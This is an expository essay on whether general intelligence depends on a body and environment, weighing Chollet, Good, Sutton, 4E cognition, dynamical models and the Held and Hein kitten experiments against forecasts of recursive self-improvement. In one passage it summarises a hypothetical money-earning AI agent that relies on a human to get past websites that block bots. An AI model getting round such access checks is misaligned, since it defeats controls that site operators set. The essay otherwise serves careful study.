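# Does general intelligence depend on a body and an environment, or can one component be scaled up alone?

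## The claim and its different versions

In 2017 François Chollet, the engineer who created the deep-learning library Keras, published an essay arguing that an "intelligence explosion" is impossible. He relies heavily on a comparison with a factory line, writing that tuning only an agent's brain will not make the agent arbitrarily more intelligent, just as speeding up the conveyor belt will not raise the line's output. In his view, intelligence grows only when mind, senses, movement and surroundings develop together. *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, quotes this passage and most of the rest of the essay and raises objections.

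The question connects a dispute in cognitive science with a forecast about AI that developed separately. From the middle of the twentieth century, most cognitive scientists treated thinking as computation, in which the senses turn stimuli into internal symbols, the brain transforms the symbols by rules, and the result is an action or a sentence. On this view, the body delivers inputs and carries out instructions. Embodied, situated, extended and enactive accounts of the mind all reject this view to some degree. The forecast is that a machine good enough at designing machines might design its own successors and far surpass human ability. If thinking depends on a body and an environment, better software alone would seem unable to start this process. Whether that follows depends on which of several claims about bodies and environments is true.

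A conveyor belt is a component, meaning one part of a larger system that engineers can improve while leaving the rest alone. In an AI system, the components include the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the training algorithm. A faster belt does not raise output if the workers along it cannot keep up. The workers are then the bottleneck, an input that limits output however much the other inputs grow. But if the belt is the slowest part of the factory, speeding it up raises output until some workstation becomes the limit. The comparison therefore needs a further premise, that the brain is not what currently limits intelligence. Chollet asserts this about people today elsewhere in the essay, but it is an empirical claim that the factory comparison cannot establish.

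### General intelligence

General intelligence is the ability to learn and perform well across a wide range of tasks and settings, including new ones. Chollet argues that it does not exist because, by the "no free lunch" theorem, no problem-solving method does better than chance on average across all possible problems. The theorem is true, but that average includes worlds where the past is no guide to the future, and we do not live in such a world.

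MIRI illustrates the point with coin flips. After M heads and N tails, Laplace's rule of succession gives heads a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) on the next flip, so after four heads and no tails it gives tails a chance of 1/6. A predictor that always gives heads 73 per cent is ideal for a coin with that bias and wrong about every other. Laplace's rule does almost as well on that coin after a couple of hundred flips, and it also copes with a coin that lands heads 7 per cent of the time. But on a sequence that repeats heads, tails, tails for ever, the rule settles at one third heads and learns nothing more, while a person spots the pattern and predicts every flip. The person is the most general predictor of the three, followed by Laplace's rule and then the fixed guess. The theorem requires only that none of them beat guessing in a world of pure noise.

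Generality in this sense comes in degrees and is always relative to some set of environments. That is a small concession to Chollet, but it does not mean that the environment is part of the agent or that the agent has a body. A coin predictor, for example, receives a string of results without touching a coin.

### Four accounts of the mind beyond the brain

Philosophers and psychologists often group the four rival accounts under the label "4E cognition", for embodied, embedded, extended and enacted. Their definitions overlap, and *4E Cognition* (Newen and Gallagher, 2026) separates the accounts partly by how strongly each ties thinking to things outside the brain.

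*Embodied cognition* is a family of views that hold that the body's form, senses and movements shape thinking or are part of it. Human eyes both face forward, so their fields of view overlap by roughly 135 degrees, which lets people judge depth well. A horse's eyes, at the sides of its head, take in almost the whole surroundings but overlap by only 65 to 80 degrees, and the horse judges depth much less finely outside that zone. Newen and Gallagher call this sort of dependence strong embodiment. In weak embodiment, thinking happens entirely in the brain, but partly in areas that handle sensing and movement. For example, when people hear the verb "kick", the area for the foot becomes active. The distinction matters for machines because a system without limbs could presumably still have internal states of the weak kind.

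*Situated* (or embedded) cognition is the view that thinking relies on its physical and social setting. For example, people who shelve books alphabetically can find one later without memorizing its place or searching every shelf. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition* cites a study by Martin and Schwartz in which children were better at working out a quarter of eight when they could move pie pieces than when they could only look at them.

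On the *extended mind* view, tools and records outside the head, such as the contacts list on a phone, can be parts of a mind. Andy Clark and David Chalmers introduced the view in 1998 with the example of Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who looks up the address of the Museum of Modern Art in his notebook. Because the notebook does for Otto what biological memory does for other people, they count it as part of his memory, provided that he always has it with him, trusts its contents and can consult it easily.

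*Enactivism* is the view that cognition is the activity of a living or self-maintaining agent making sense of its surroundings through action. For example, a person's view of a table changes as they walk round it, and enactivists hold that seeing the table consists largely of a practical grasp of such changes. They disagree about how much else a mind requires. One group regards thinking as a richer form of the process by which a bacterium maintains itself, while another concentrates on the link between movement and sensation. A camera on wheels might meet the second group's requirements but probably not the first's.

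The claim draws on the work of the psychologist James Gibson, who argued in the 1960s and 1970s that a moving animal picks up what it needs from the changing pattern of light, without having to infer it from poor data. He also argued that an animal perceives things by what it can do with them. A chair, for example, affords sitting. Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch launched the enactive approach in *The Embodied Mind* (1991). The roboticist Rodney Brooks brought related ideas into AI in two 1991 papers. In *Intelligence Without Reason*, he named situatedness and embodiment as the two cornerstones of a new approach. In *Intelligence Without Representation*, he described mobile robots that found their way around ordinary offices with no central system in charge, because each layer of control linked sensing directly to action.

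### The case for scaling one learner

The opposing view draws on the history of AI. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) found the same pattern repeatedly in seventy years of research. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program, and the program improves for a while and then stalls. Eventually a more general method that relies on search or learning and uses far more computation overtakes it.

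In 1997, a program that relied on deep search beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had spent years encoding what people know about chess. Some twenty years later, search succeeded at Go when combined with self-play, in which a program learns by playing against itself. In computer vision, networks with very little built-in structure replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes. Sutton argues that this happens because computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper, so any method that can use more of it eventually outperforms the others.

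His example from speech recognition should especially trouble defenders of embodiment. In a 1970s competition sponsored by DARPA, the American defence research agency, some entrants gave their programs expert knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Statistical methods won, so knowledge of the part of the body that produces speech turned out to be unnecessary.

Extending this pattern leads to a strong position, that a single general learner with enough data and computation can acquire whatever a child gets from a body and a culture, and that engineers need not supply the body or the culture piece by piece. Sutton does not go that far. His lesson concerns what engineers should build into a learner and does not specify what the learner must learn from. He wants agents that discover the complexity of the outside world for themselves, which an agent cut off from the world could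 hardly do.

His evidence also doesn't show that a component can improve alone. In every one of his cases, the computation grew because chip makers supplied more of it. A model that improves as more chips arrive depends on progress outside itself. His cases are good evidence for scaling, but much weaker evidence that a model could keep the scaling going by itself.

That thought has its classic source in the statistician I. J. Good. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasoned as follows:

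1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
3. An "intelligence explosion" would then follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

Good thought the last step "unquestionably" true, in the wording that organism.earth's collection of quotations from Good preserves. It is the weakest of the three. Suppose that each generation of machines does design a better one, but that each improvement is half the size of the one before: 10 points, then 5, then 2.5. The machines go on improving for ever and the total gain never reaches 20 points. Good also moves from designing a machine to having it, and between the two lie factories, electricity and test runs. (He did write that memory and meaning need "embodiment"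 in such a machine, but he apparently meant their realisation in hardware, on the model of groups of neurons, and not arms or eyes.)

The philosopher David Thorstad adds the missing premise about speed to the modern hypothesis. In his version, artificial agents gain the ability to improve their own intelligence, which then grows at a rapidly accelerating rate. The first part is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system's gains in ability help produce its next gains. The second part amounts to self-sustaining acceleration if progress speeds up without growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. "Runaway gains" is an informal name for the resulting rapid growth in capability. The machines with the halving improvements have recursive self-improvement but no acceleration.

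### Four claims that come apart

People who argue from embodiment against runaway gains in intelligence may rely on any of four claims, and they can easily switch from one to another partway through the argument.

1. The developmental claim: human intelligence develops through a body and a culture.
2. The constitutive claim: body and environment are parts of cognition, not only causes of it.
3. The necessity claim: any general intelligence needs a body, or at least an environment.
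4. The bottleneck claim: the parts outside the model limit how fast capability can grow.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the constitutive claim, the most philosophical version, with a scone. Baking powder and a hot oven both make the scone rise, but only the baking powder is part of the scone. The dispute is over whether Otto's notebook and a speaker's gesturing hands are part of thinking, like the baking powder, or only help cause it, like the oven. Defenders of the constitutive claim often appeal to coupling, in which two systems continuously affect how each other changes. For example, a writer's half-formed thought leads to a scribble, which prompts a new thought, which leads to another scribble. The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa reply that interaction does not make one thing part of another. A bowling ball interacts with the surface of the alley as it spins,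 but its spinning does not extend into the alley. Defenders answer that they are making a more modest claim, that the paper is part of the system that produces the writing, even if no thinking takes place in the paper.

This dispute matters less to AI than its prominence suggests. Even if an AI system depends on its surroundings only as a cause, they can still hold it back, just as a baker can't make scones without an oven even though the oven isn't an ingredient. And even if the constitutive claim is correct, it doesn't follow that minds need bodies. Lawrence Shapiro points out that the argument from Otto's notebook depends on the assumption that only what a thing does matters, not what it is made of. On that reasoning, a body is one way among others of getting certain jobs done.

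The developmental claim can hold even if the necessity claim fails, as Go shows on a small scale. Human masters learn the game from teachers, opponents and a vast store of recorded games, and no one reaches the top without them. AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, had no hands, no teachers and no human games to study. According to MIRI, it far surpassed every human player after three days of playing against itself. How people acquire a skill is therefore a poor guide to what the skill requires. People may need company and daylight to develop normally only because human children have always had both, so there was no selection pressure to develop without them.

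Go is one narrow skill, and AlphaGo Zero did have an environment, since each move changed the board it faced next. The example is evidence against the need for a body or a culture, but not against the need for an environment. *Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, proposed studying complete agents in operating systems and databases, arguing that robotics is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. A program that deletes a file and must then work without it has an environment in the relevant sense, though it has no body in the ordinary sense. The necessity claim would fail altogether only if a system became generally intelligent from a fixed archive, without ever acting on anything. The way children develop does not rule out such a system.

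AlphaGo Zero also shows how the necessity claim can hold while the bottleneck claim fails. It could not have learned without a game to play. But the game ran inside the computer, at the computer's speed, so needing an environment added at most three days to its training. If a system had to learn from harvests, each result would take about a year.

Two research projects can both require an experiment but benefit very differently from faster thinking. If a ten-day project consists of nine days of thinking and one day of waiting for an experiment, making the thinking a thousand times faster shortens the project to just over one day, so research goes nearly ten times as fast. If the project instead consists of one day of thinking and nine days of waiting, the same improvement saves about a tenth of the time.

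The bottleneck claim could also be true even if the necessity claim were false. A mind that needed no body or environment might still have to wait for chips before it could train a successor.

### What would count as evidence

Each claim has to be tested with different evidence. For the developmental claim, the evidence comes from animals that can see but cannot steer their own movement, and from people who grew up without a limb, a sense or normal social contact. If people with very restricted movement reach normal intelligence, only a weaker version of the claim can be true, namely that intelligence needs some way to sense or act on the world, but no particular one.

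Experiments bear on the constitutive claim less directly. They can establish that interfering with the body, or with the brain areas that control it, disturbs a person's understanding of a word. Concluding that the body is part of cognition also requires a criterion for what counts as a part, and Newen and Gallagher expect the debate to stay unresolved until the two sides agree on such central concepts.

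The necessity claim is universal, so it would be refuted by a single system that has no body and clearly does well across many unfamiliar tasks. The result would be stronger if the system also had no environment to act on. Failures are harder to interpret, since a weak system may lack data or training rather than a body. A performance gap that persists as models grow but closes once they can act would be better evidence for the claim. Models trained on text complicate the test because people with bodies wrote the text. Some philosophers hold that a model with no body can get its grounding (the connection of symbols to something outside them that fixes what they stand for) indirectly through this text.

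None of this bears directly on the bottleneck claim, which is about rates. Testing that claim requires knowing how much AI progress increases when one input grows and the others stay fixed. Economists express this as an elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in one input. It also matters whether researchers can work around a scarce input, for example by replacing a large experiment with several small ones or a physical trial with a simulation. The data for this come from AI laboratories and the supply of chips, not from arguments about whether Otto's notebook is part of his mind.

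## Theoretical arguments for coupling, and for grounding without a body

### Agent and environment as a pair of equations

Researchers who take the dynamical approach to cognition describe a mind in the way a physicist describes a pendulum, by giving rules for how its state changes from moment to moment. In Randall Beer's *A dynamical systems perspective on agent-environment interaction* (1995), an agent and its environment are two such systems, and each influences how the other changes:

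dx_A/dt = A(x_A, S(x_E))

dx_E/dt = E(x_E, M(x_A))

Here x_A is the state of the agent and x_E is the state of the environment. The sensors, S, turn the state of the environment into an input to the agent. The muscles or motors, M, turn the state of the agent into an action on the environment. For example, when someone carries a full cup of coffee across a room, each hand movement tilts the coffee, and seeing it tilt changes the next movement. Someone who knew only A, the rule for the person, could not predict the walk, because the person's input depends on what the coffee does.

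In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025), the same scheme works in separate steps. The agent's state determines its action, the environment responds with a new state and a sensor reading, and the agent updates its own state from that reading. This fits both an animal and a program that edits files, so the mathematics requires an environment but not a body.

Beer tested the approach on a very simple simulated creature, described in *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (2003). The creature is a disc that slides left and right while objects fall towards it, and it has to catch circles and avoid diamonds. It has seven rays that register distance and a network of fourteen artificial neurons. An evolutionary algorithm adjusted the network by making random changes and keeping the useful ones. After 80 generations the best creature averaged 99.83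 per cent on its 24 test positions and 97.08 per cent on 10,000 random ones. It tells the shapes apart by moving. It centres the object in its view and then scans from side to side, narrowing its sweeps if the object is a circle and making a large swerve away if it is a diamond. Beer concludes that such behaviour cannot properly be attributed to any one component.

That conclusion is about how to explain behaviour, and it does not carry over to how to improve it. The algorithm changed only the network's connection strengths and other internal settings. The body, the rays and the falling objects stayed the same, so all the improvement came from changing one component. But the fixed parts did limit the result. The creature always wrongly catches a diamond that starts exactly above it, because the body, the network and the scene are all symmetrical and nothing makes it go left rather than right.

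Buhrmann, Di Paolo and Barandiaran (2013), in *A Dynamical Systems Account of Sensorimotor Contingencies*, separate the role of the body and environment from that of the agent's internal state. The body and environment determine how the senses would change with every possible movement. For example, turning the head changes the delay between a sound's arrival at one ear and at the other. The agent's internal state determines which movements it actually makes, and the same body and environment allow infinitely many ways of behaving. A better brain in the same body can therefore find more useful movements, to a degree that varies from case to case, but it cannot get a sensation that the body and environment rule out.

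### The Watt governor

The best-known example of the dynamical approach is the Watt governor, an eighteenth-century device that keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. Two metal balls hang from hinged arms on a spindle that the engine turns. If the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards, and the rising arms gradually close the steam valve. The engine slows, the balls sink, and the valve opens again.

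A digital controller could do the same job by measuring the speed, comparing it with a target, calculating a correction and adjusting the valve. The governor has no separate steps, because everything in it happens continuously and at once. In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder used the governor to suggest that cognition might also be continuous mutual adjustment rather than symbol manipulation.

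Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, give a standard form of the equations:

d²ψ/dt² = (nω)² sin ψ cos ψ − (g/l) sin ψ − (b/m) dψ/dt

I dω/dt = k cos ψ − G

The angle of the arms from the vertical is ψ, and the speed of the engine is ω. The arms respond to the outward push of the spinning, gravity (g) and friction at the hinges (b). The engine responds to the drive from the steam, which weakens as the arms rise, and to its load (G). The other letters are constants: n for the gearing, l for the length of the arms, m for the mass of a ball, I for the inertia of the flywheel and k for the strength of the steam. The arms and the engine are coupled because ω appears in the equation for the arms and ψ appears in the equation for the engine.

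At a steady speed, cos ψ equals G/k. Whether the engine returns to that speed after a small disturbance depends on both halves. The usual mathematical test of stability, applied to these equations near a steady speed ω₀, gives the condition

b/m > 2G/(Iω₀)

The left side describes the governor and the right side the engine. If a mechanic polishes the hinges until b/m falls below the threshold, the next small disturbance will make the engine surge and slow in widening swings, even though the mechanic has not touched the engine.

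The governor is less useful as an argument against internal representation. The philosopher William Bechtel replied to van Gelder that the angle of the arms represents the engine's speed. Baltieri and colleagues go further and derive the governor's behaviour near its steady speed from a predictive model, as if it expected a certain arm angle and acted to correct any error. In their view, the model belongs to the observer, and the governor does not literally predict anything. They consider it a weakness of predictive theories of the mind that almost any system can be redescribed in this way. They also point out that one could equally well call the engine the agent and the governor its environment.

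A dynamical description also doesn't exclude a computational one. In 2007 Phattanasri, Chiel and Beer evolved small networks that learned which of two smells signalled edible food, and relearned it whenever the smells swapped meanings. One successful network with three neurons worked like a finite state machine, a simple kind of computer that moves between a few distinct states according to its inputs. Van Gelder is right that a mind could be a continuous system coupled to its surroundings, but such a system could also be a computer.

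### How a change to one part can cause growth

A simpler pair of equations makes it possible to follow growth in numbers. It is an invented illustration, not a model from Beer or van Gelder:

dx/dt = −x + a·y

dy/dt = −y + b·x

Let x be an agent's capability and y the resources in its surroundings. On its own, each fades away. The number a measures how much the agent gains from its surroundings, and b measures how much the surroundings gain from the agent. To see whether the pair grows, suppose that x and y both change at the same proportional rate r. Then (r + 1)x = a·y and (r + 1)y = b·x, and multiplying the two gives (r + 1)² = ab. When ab is positive, the larger of the two possible rates is

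r = −1 + √(ab)

With b fixed at 0.5, the rate is about −0.29 when a is 1, so the effect of any initial push dies away. When a is 4.5, the rate is +0.5, and x and y both double about every 1.4 units of time if they start at 3 and 1. Decay changes to growth at a = 2.

Stability here is a property of the pair, since neither x nor y can grow without the other. Yet changing only how much the agent gains from the same surroundings turned decay into growth. Even if intelligence arises from coupling, as Chollet believes, that alone does not rule out runaway growth from improving one part.

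A critic of runaway growth could reach that conclusion by adding an assumption about the environment. If the surroundings counteract the agent's growth, so that b is negative, then x and y swing back to rest however large a becomes. A limit on resources would also work. If y cannot rise above 10 and a = 4.5, the agent's capability levels off at 45, and doubling a would only double that ceiling. But capability would still have grown fifteenfold from its starting value of 3, so it matters a great deal how far away the limit is. The example also leaves out recursive self-improvement, because a stays fixed. If a rose with x, the growth rate would itself increase until the limit took effect.

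### The extended mind and the objection from coupling

Clark and Chalmers defended a version of the view that when an agent and its surroundings behave as a unit, the mind is the whole unit. They argued that if we would call a process thinking when it happens inside the head, we should also call it thinking when it happens outside. Besides Otto and his notebook, they discuss the video game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into slots. A player can rotate a shape in the imagination, which takes about a second, or press a button to rotate it on the screen, which takes about 0.3 seconds including the time to choose the button. Players often rotate a shape on the screen to find out whether it fits. Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to count only the imagined rotation as thinking.

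Adams and Aizawa object that coupling does not make one thing part of another. They also propose that something counts as thought only if it has meaning in its own right. By this test, Otto's notebook is not part of his memory, however much he relies on it, because its words mean something only through people's agreement about what English words mean.

*The Dynamically Extended Mind* (2013) answers the objection with a simulation of interacting agents whose networks are about as simple as possible. On its own, a system with one continuously changing quantity and a fixed rule cannot oscillate. It can only settle down, stay put, or increase or decrease without limit. Once two such agents interact, the activity in each network can become high-dimensional and chaotic, so explaining what happens inside one agent requires describing the whole loop. The paper concludes that the extended mind follows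 from a general principle about coupled systems.

The simulation shows that interaction can give a component abilities it lacks by itself, but not that the other agent is part of its mind. The argument's generality is a problem because the model, according to the paper, applies equally well to interacting cells and duetting birds. By the same reasoning, if the governor had a mind, the steam engine would be part of it. Buhrmann and colleagues treat the line between agent and environment as a choice that the modeller makes for convenience and then has to stick to. If they are right, the equations don't determine where a mind ends, and Adams and Aizawa are justified in asking for a further criterion.

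For an AI system, the choice of boundary affects what counts as improving "one component". Improving a model's stored notes improves its mind if the notes are part of that mind, and otherwise gives the same mind better tools, though the system completes the same tasks either way.

### The argument from self-maintenance

Enactivists have a separate reason to doubt that a mind could exist without a body, based on why things matter to an agent. A bacterium must keep rebuilding itself from the materials around it or it dies, so sugar is good for it and poison is bad for it, whatever an observer may think. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called this self-production "autopoiesis" and held that living is itself a process of cognition. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio similarly argues that rational choice depends on the regulation of a living body. Nothing is at stake for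 a chess program when it loses a game. If understanding requires that things matter to the one who understands, and if things matter only to a being that must keep itself alive, then chess programs and language models understand nothing.

In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) reply that survival is just one difficult, long-running goal. The physical world is rich in information and constantly changing, so staying alive in it takes intelligence. In their view, a sufficiently complex goal in a sufficiently complex digital environment would take intelligence too.

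This is a good reply to the claim that only living things can be capable. Survival does not reliably lead to intelligence either, since bacteria survive very well with little of it. The reply does not answer the enactivist's question of whose goal the machine is pursuing, because a harder goal set by a programmer is still the programmer's goal. But if enactivists rely only on this point, their argument no longer counts against the machine that Good imagined, because a machine can design better machines without caring whether it succeeds. The argument from self-maintenance is therefore stronger as an account of meaning than as a case for limits on what machines can do.

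### Grounding without a body

Ma and Narayanan begin their own argument by defining embodiment and intelligence. They call an agent embodied only if it is present in physical space, and describe every other environment as digital. They call an agent intelligent if it has motivation, makes predictions, understands causes and learns from experience. They then ask whether each property requires grounding and whether it requires a body.

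They argue that motivation requires grounding because an agent with a goal must rank some situations above others. A program with information only about which words tend to follow which has no basis for such a ranking, so the basis must come from outside the symbols. In practice, people rate a language model's answers, and developers train the model towards the higher-rated ones. The model needs no body for this, but the raters have bodies. Someone who thinks that values come from bodily life could therefore say that the model's values come from the raters'.

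Ma and Narayanan hold that prediction is the exception, requiring neither grounding nor a body. Language models predict text from statistical patterns well enough to pass versions of the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person through conversation.

Ma and Narayanan argue that understanding causes requires interaction. Rain follows a falling barometer, but pushing the needle down by hand does not bring rain, and the obvious way to find this out is to push it. A digital environment with consistent rules allows such experiments. The need for interaction is the most doubtful of the four steps, because one can also learn about the barometer by reading about someone else's experiment. Ma and Narayanan claim that a program which never interacts could not generalise beyond its training, but this has to be settled by experiments on language models, not by definition.

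Learning from experience requires a way of valuing outcomes and a method of reaching better ones. Grounding provides the values, as it did for motivation. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn more reward, provides the method. It has produced programs that play chess and Go at a superhuman level without a body. Ma and Narayanan conclude that intelligence requires grounding but not embodiment.

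Ma and Narayanan's conclusion that intelligence requires grounding but not a body depends partly on how they define intelligence. They drew their four properties from five published definitions, none of which mentions a body. One is by Chollet, who defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a learner turns experience and prior knowledge into new skills. Ma and Narayanan defend the four properties as jointly sufficient for intelligence, which supports only their claim about bodies. If the properties are sufficient, then a possible agent that has all four and no body shows that bodies are unnecessary. To show that grounding is necessary, they would have to prove that nothing could be intelligent without a property that depends on grounding. They add that prediction alone would satisfy none of the five definitions, but this does not rule out intelligence based on some other combination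 of abilities that doesn't require grounding.

Ma and Narayanan define intelligence as mastery of one's own environment, so an agent that exists only on the internet can be fully intelligent with no feeling for weight or balance. But an agent that could not make sense of a leaking pipe would be less general as a result. They think a machine could in principle learn such things from images and sound. They concede that bodily experience may be the only practical way to learn them, and that artificial intelligence will probably arise first in embodied systems.

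They answer two further objections. The first is that computers are physical objects and so already have bodies. They reply that the same program gives the same result on any suitable machine. But the time and electricity it takes differ between machines, and a forecast about the speed of progress depends on those. The second objection is that digital environments carry too little information to stand in for the real world. They reply that breaking a signal into discrete samples need not lose anything, since one can reconstruct a sound exactly from samples taken at more than twice its highest frequency. They accept that simulating a rich and consistent world is hard, but regard this as a practical constraint.

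Ma and Narayanan imagine a language model on a server that has to earn a certain amount of money in a fixed time. It writes and sells small programs, compares the returns from different kinds of work and expands whatever pays best. The model has no body, but a cooperative human carries out its instructions when a task requires transferring money, verifying an identity or getting past a website that blocks bots. They also assume that computation and energy are so abundant that running the model costs essentially nothing. That assumption is reasonable for asking whether such an agent could be intelligent, but it leaves out the bottlenecks that would determine how fast the agent could improve.

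### The hypothesis that embodiment is necessary

Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, a report from an August 2025 workshop on combining neuroscience with AI. They hypothesise that embodiment is necessary, though perhaps not sufficient, for general intelligence. They observe that the only agents everyone agrees are intelligent have bodies, and they see an evolutionary continuity between the flexible behaviour of octopuses, dolphins and chimpanzees and that of humans. They expect that an agent that explores a complex environment, changes it and is changed by it would develop an understanding of that environment and a useful sense of reward and punishment.

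The fact that every known intelligence has a body is weak evidence that general intelligence requires one. Every known intelligence also evolved and has cells, and few people would infer that a general intelligence must have cells. The evolutionary argument is also limited, because it only concerns how human intelligence arose.

Much of the disagreement with Ma and Narayanan is over the definition of embodiment. Fellous and colleagues count a simulated system as embodied if it has sensors, actuators, a persistent identity and a body subject to the physics of its world. Ma and Narayanan sometimes call such cases "virtual embodiment", but their definition requires presence in physical space.

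| System | Embodied by Ma and Narayanan's definition? | Embodied by Fellous and colleagues' definition? |
|---|---|---|
| An autonomous walking robot | Yes | Yes |
| A simulated octopus in a simulated sea | No | Yes |
| A web agent with tools and stored files | No | Doubtful, since it has feedback but no bodily form |
| A text model that never acts | No | No |

Ma and Narayanan have no reason to disagree with Fellous and colleagues about the simulated octopus, except over what to call it. But they could have a substantive disagreement about the web agent. Ma and Narayanan think it could be fully intelligent, while Fellous and colleagues would presumably expect it to fall short because it lacks a body that meets resistance from a physical world, real or simulated.

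The definition of intelligence also affects the conclusion here. Fellous and colleagues, who argue for the hypothesis, describe intelligence as adaptive behaviour that lets an organism learn, survive and reproduce in a changing environment. If only organisms qualify, intelligence requires a body almost by definition. They also allow that language models may already show "simulated" general intelligence, and suggest that embodiment may be the key to the "actual" kind. A simulated calculation still gives a real answer, unlike a simulated storm, which makes nobody wet. If simulated intelligence is like the calculation in this respect, the distinction does not matter for predicting what AI systems will be able to do.

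Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, defend a more limited role for the body. They attribute the most distinctive human achievements, such as symphonies and scientific theories, to invention, complex inference, embodiment and self-awareness, together with language. Of these, they think chatbots currently lack only embodiment and, apparently, awareness. But they also trace human achievement to communities that accumulate knowledge through written language, and chatbots have access to much of that knowledge. Their account therefore gives more support to the claim that bodies helped people reach these achievements than to the claim that every later participant must have a body.

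### Learning from interaction and learning a model of the world

Some researchers take a position between these two, wanting machines to learn from a world but not insisting on a physical body. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that learning from human data is approaching its limits, because valuable new discoveries lie beyond what people have written down. They want agents that act over long periods and learn from the consequences, with rewards that come from the environment and not from a person's opinion of the answer. A health assistant, for example, could learn from a user's heart rate and sleep. Their view on the need for a body is close to Ma and Narayanan's, since an agent can get such experience through a computer. But they consider continual contact with the world far more important than anything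 a model could learn from a fixed archive.

Silver, Sutton and others had earlier argued that maximising a sufficiently rich reward is enough to produce intelligent behaviour. Ma and Narayanan broadly agree but add that the reward must be grounded in real-world utility. Grounding the reward this way can slow learning because feedback may arrive late. For example, whether an assistant's advice improved someone's sleep isn't clear until the next morning.

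Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, is closer to the embodied side. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed a system built around a world model, a component that predicts what will happen next and how an action would change it. The system would learn much of this by watching, as infants seem to, and would predict the important features of a scene but not every detail. It could then plan by trying out actions in the model before taking them. His design also includes a fixed module that registers something like pain or hunger, an engineered substitute for the needs that enactivists find in living things. Strict enactivists would not accept the substitute, because the machine does not build or maintain itself.

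In terms of Beer's equations, a world model is the agent's approximation of E, the rule by which the environment changes. An agent with a good approximation can practise against it at the speed of its own hardware and needs the real environment less often. But small errors compound. If each predicted step has a 99 per cent chance of being right and a single mistake ruins the plan, a plan of 100 steps succeeds only about 37 per cent of the time. The agent therefore has to return to the real environment to correct its model, and the more often it must do this, the more the environment slows it down.

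### Many requirements and a single improvement

In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026) lists 23 requirements, including the grounding of symbols, drawn from AI research, anthropology, law and economics. According to Bakshi, these belong to different levels of description, and no level can be reduced to another, much as money cannot be defined in terms of physics because coins, banknotes and bank records share no physical property that makes them money. Bakshi infers that no single advance in architecture, and no amount of scaling by itself, can produce artificial general intelligence, because an advance at one level is not in itself progress at the others.

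The inference assumes that if one thing cannot be reduced to another, it cannot be changed by it. Economics cannot be reduced to chemistry, yet artificial fertiliser, a single advance in chemistry, transformed the economics of farming. A better learning algorithm might similarly allow a system to acquire grounding, social skill and an understanding of institutions from the same stream of experience, even though each needs its own vocabulary to describe. Whether one improvement can have such wide effects depends on what the system can learn from and how quickly its surroundings respond, neither of which can be determined from even a complete list of requirements.

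## Laboratory experiments that separate action from perception and thought

Researchers can test directly what action contributes by giving two learners the same input and letting only one of them control it. The best-known experiment of this kind used kittens, and later researchers tried something similar with neurons in a dish. Psychologists have also tested whether people use the brain's movement areas to understand sentences about actions.

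### Kittens on a carousel

In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein reported on ten pairs of kittens. They raised eight of the pairs in darkness until the kittens were about eight to twelve weeks old. The other two pairs had already seen patterned light, but only while held still. Each pair then spent three hours a day inside a drum with striped walls. One kitten walked around in a harness at one end of a pivoting arm, and the other rode in a small gondola at the other end. Chains and gears passed the walker's movements on to the gondola, so both kittens saw the stripes move in much the same way. For the rest of the day they lived in the dark with their mothers and littermates. The passive kittens could walk freely there, so they had practice at both walking and seeing, but never at the same time.

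Held and Hein then lowered each kitten towards the edge of a table. A normal kitten stretches out its forepaws when it sees the surface getting close, but only the active kittens did this. In a second test, each kitten stood on a board across the middle of a glass sheet, with a patterned surface just beneath the glass on one side and far below it on the other. On this "visual cliff", the active kittens stepped down on the shallow side every time, while the passive kittens chose the two sides about equally often.

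The passive kittens were neither blind nor paralysed. Their pupils reacted to light, their eyes followed moving objects, and they put out their paws when something touched them. After 48 hours of moving freely in a lit room, they passed both tests.

Held and Hein proposed that an animal learns to guide its movements by comparing what it does with what it sees next. When the active kitten stepped forward, the stripes shifted by a matching amount, and when it turned left, they swept right. After enough steps, it could learn which movement went with which change in the view. The passive kitten saw the same changes, but its own leg movements did not predict them.

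The sample was small, but the difference was so consistent that chance is an unlikely explanation. A more serious weakness is that both tests measure whether an animal uses what it sees to steer its limbs. A kitten might see a drop perfectly well and still not know how to move its legs in response, so the experiment is much better evidence about visually guided movement than about sight.

In a further experiment in 1967, Hein and Held studied kittens that could walk about in the light but wore collars that hid their own legs. The kittens stretched out their paws when a surface approached, but when the surface was made of prongs with gaps between them, they could not aim their paws at the prongs. Seeing that a surface is near and placing a paw accurately on part of it are different skills, and the second seems to require seeing one's own limbs move.

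According to a later progress report by Hein, kittens cannot learn to reach for things by sight until they have learned to walk by sight. He suspected that all of this learning depends on eye movements, which might give an animal an innate link between seeing and moving. If he was right, the passive kittens were not completely passive, because they could still control some of what they saw by moving their eyes and heads.

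### Attention as a rival explanation

The active kittens may have learned more because they paid more attention. A kitten that has to walk around a drum probably watches where it is going, while one riding in a gondola can doze.

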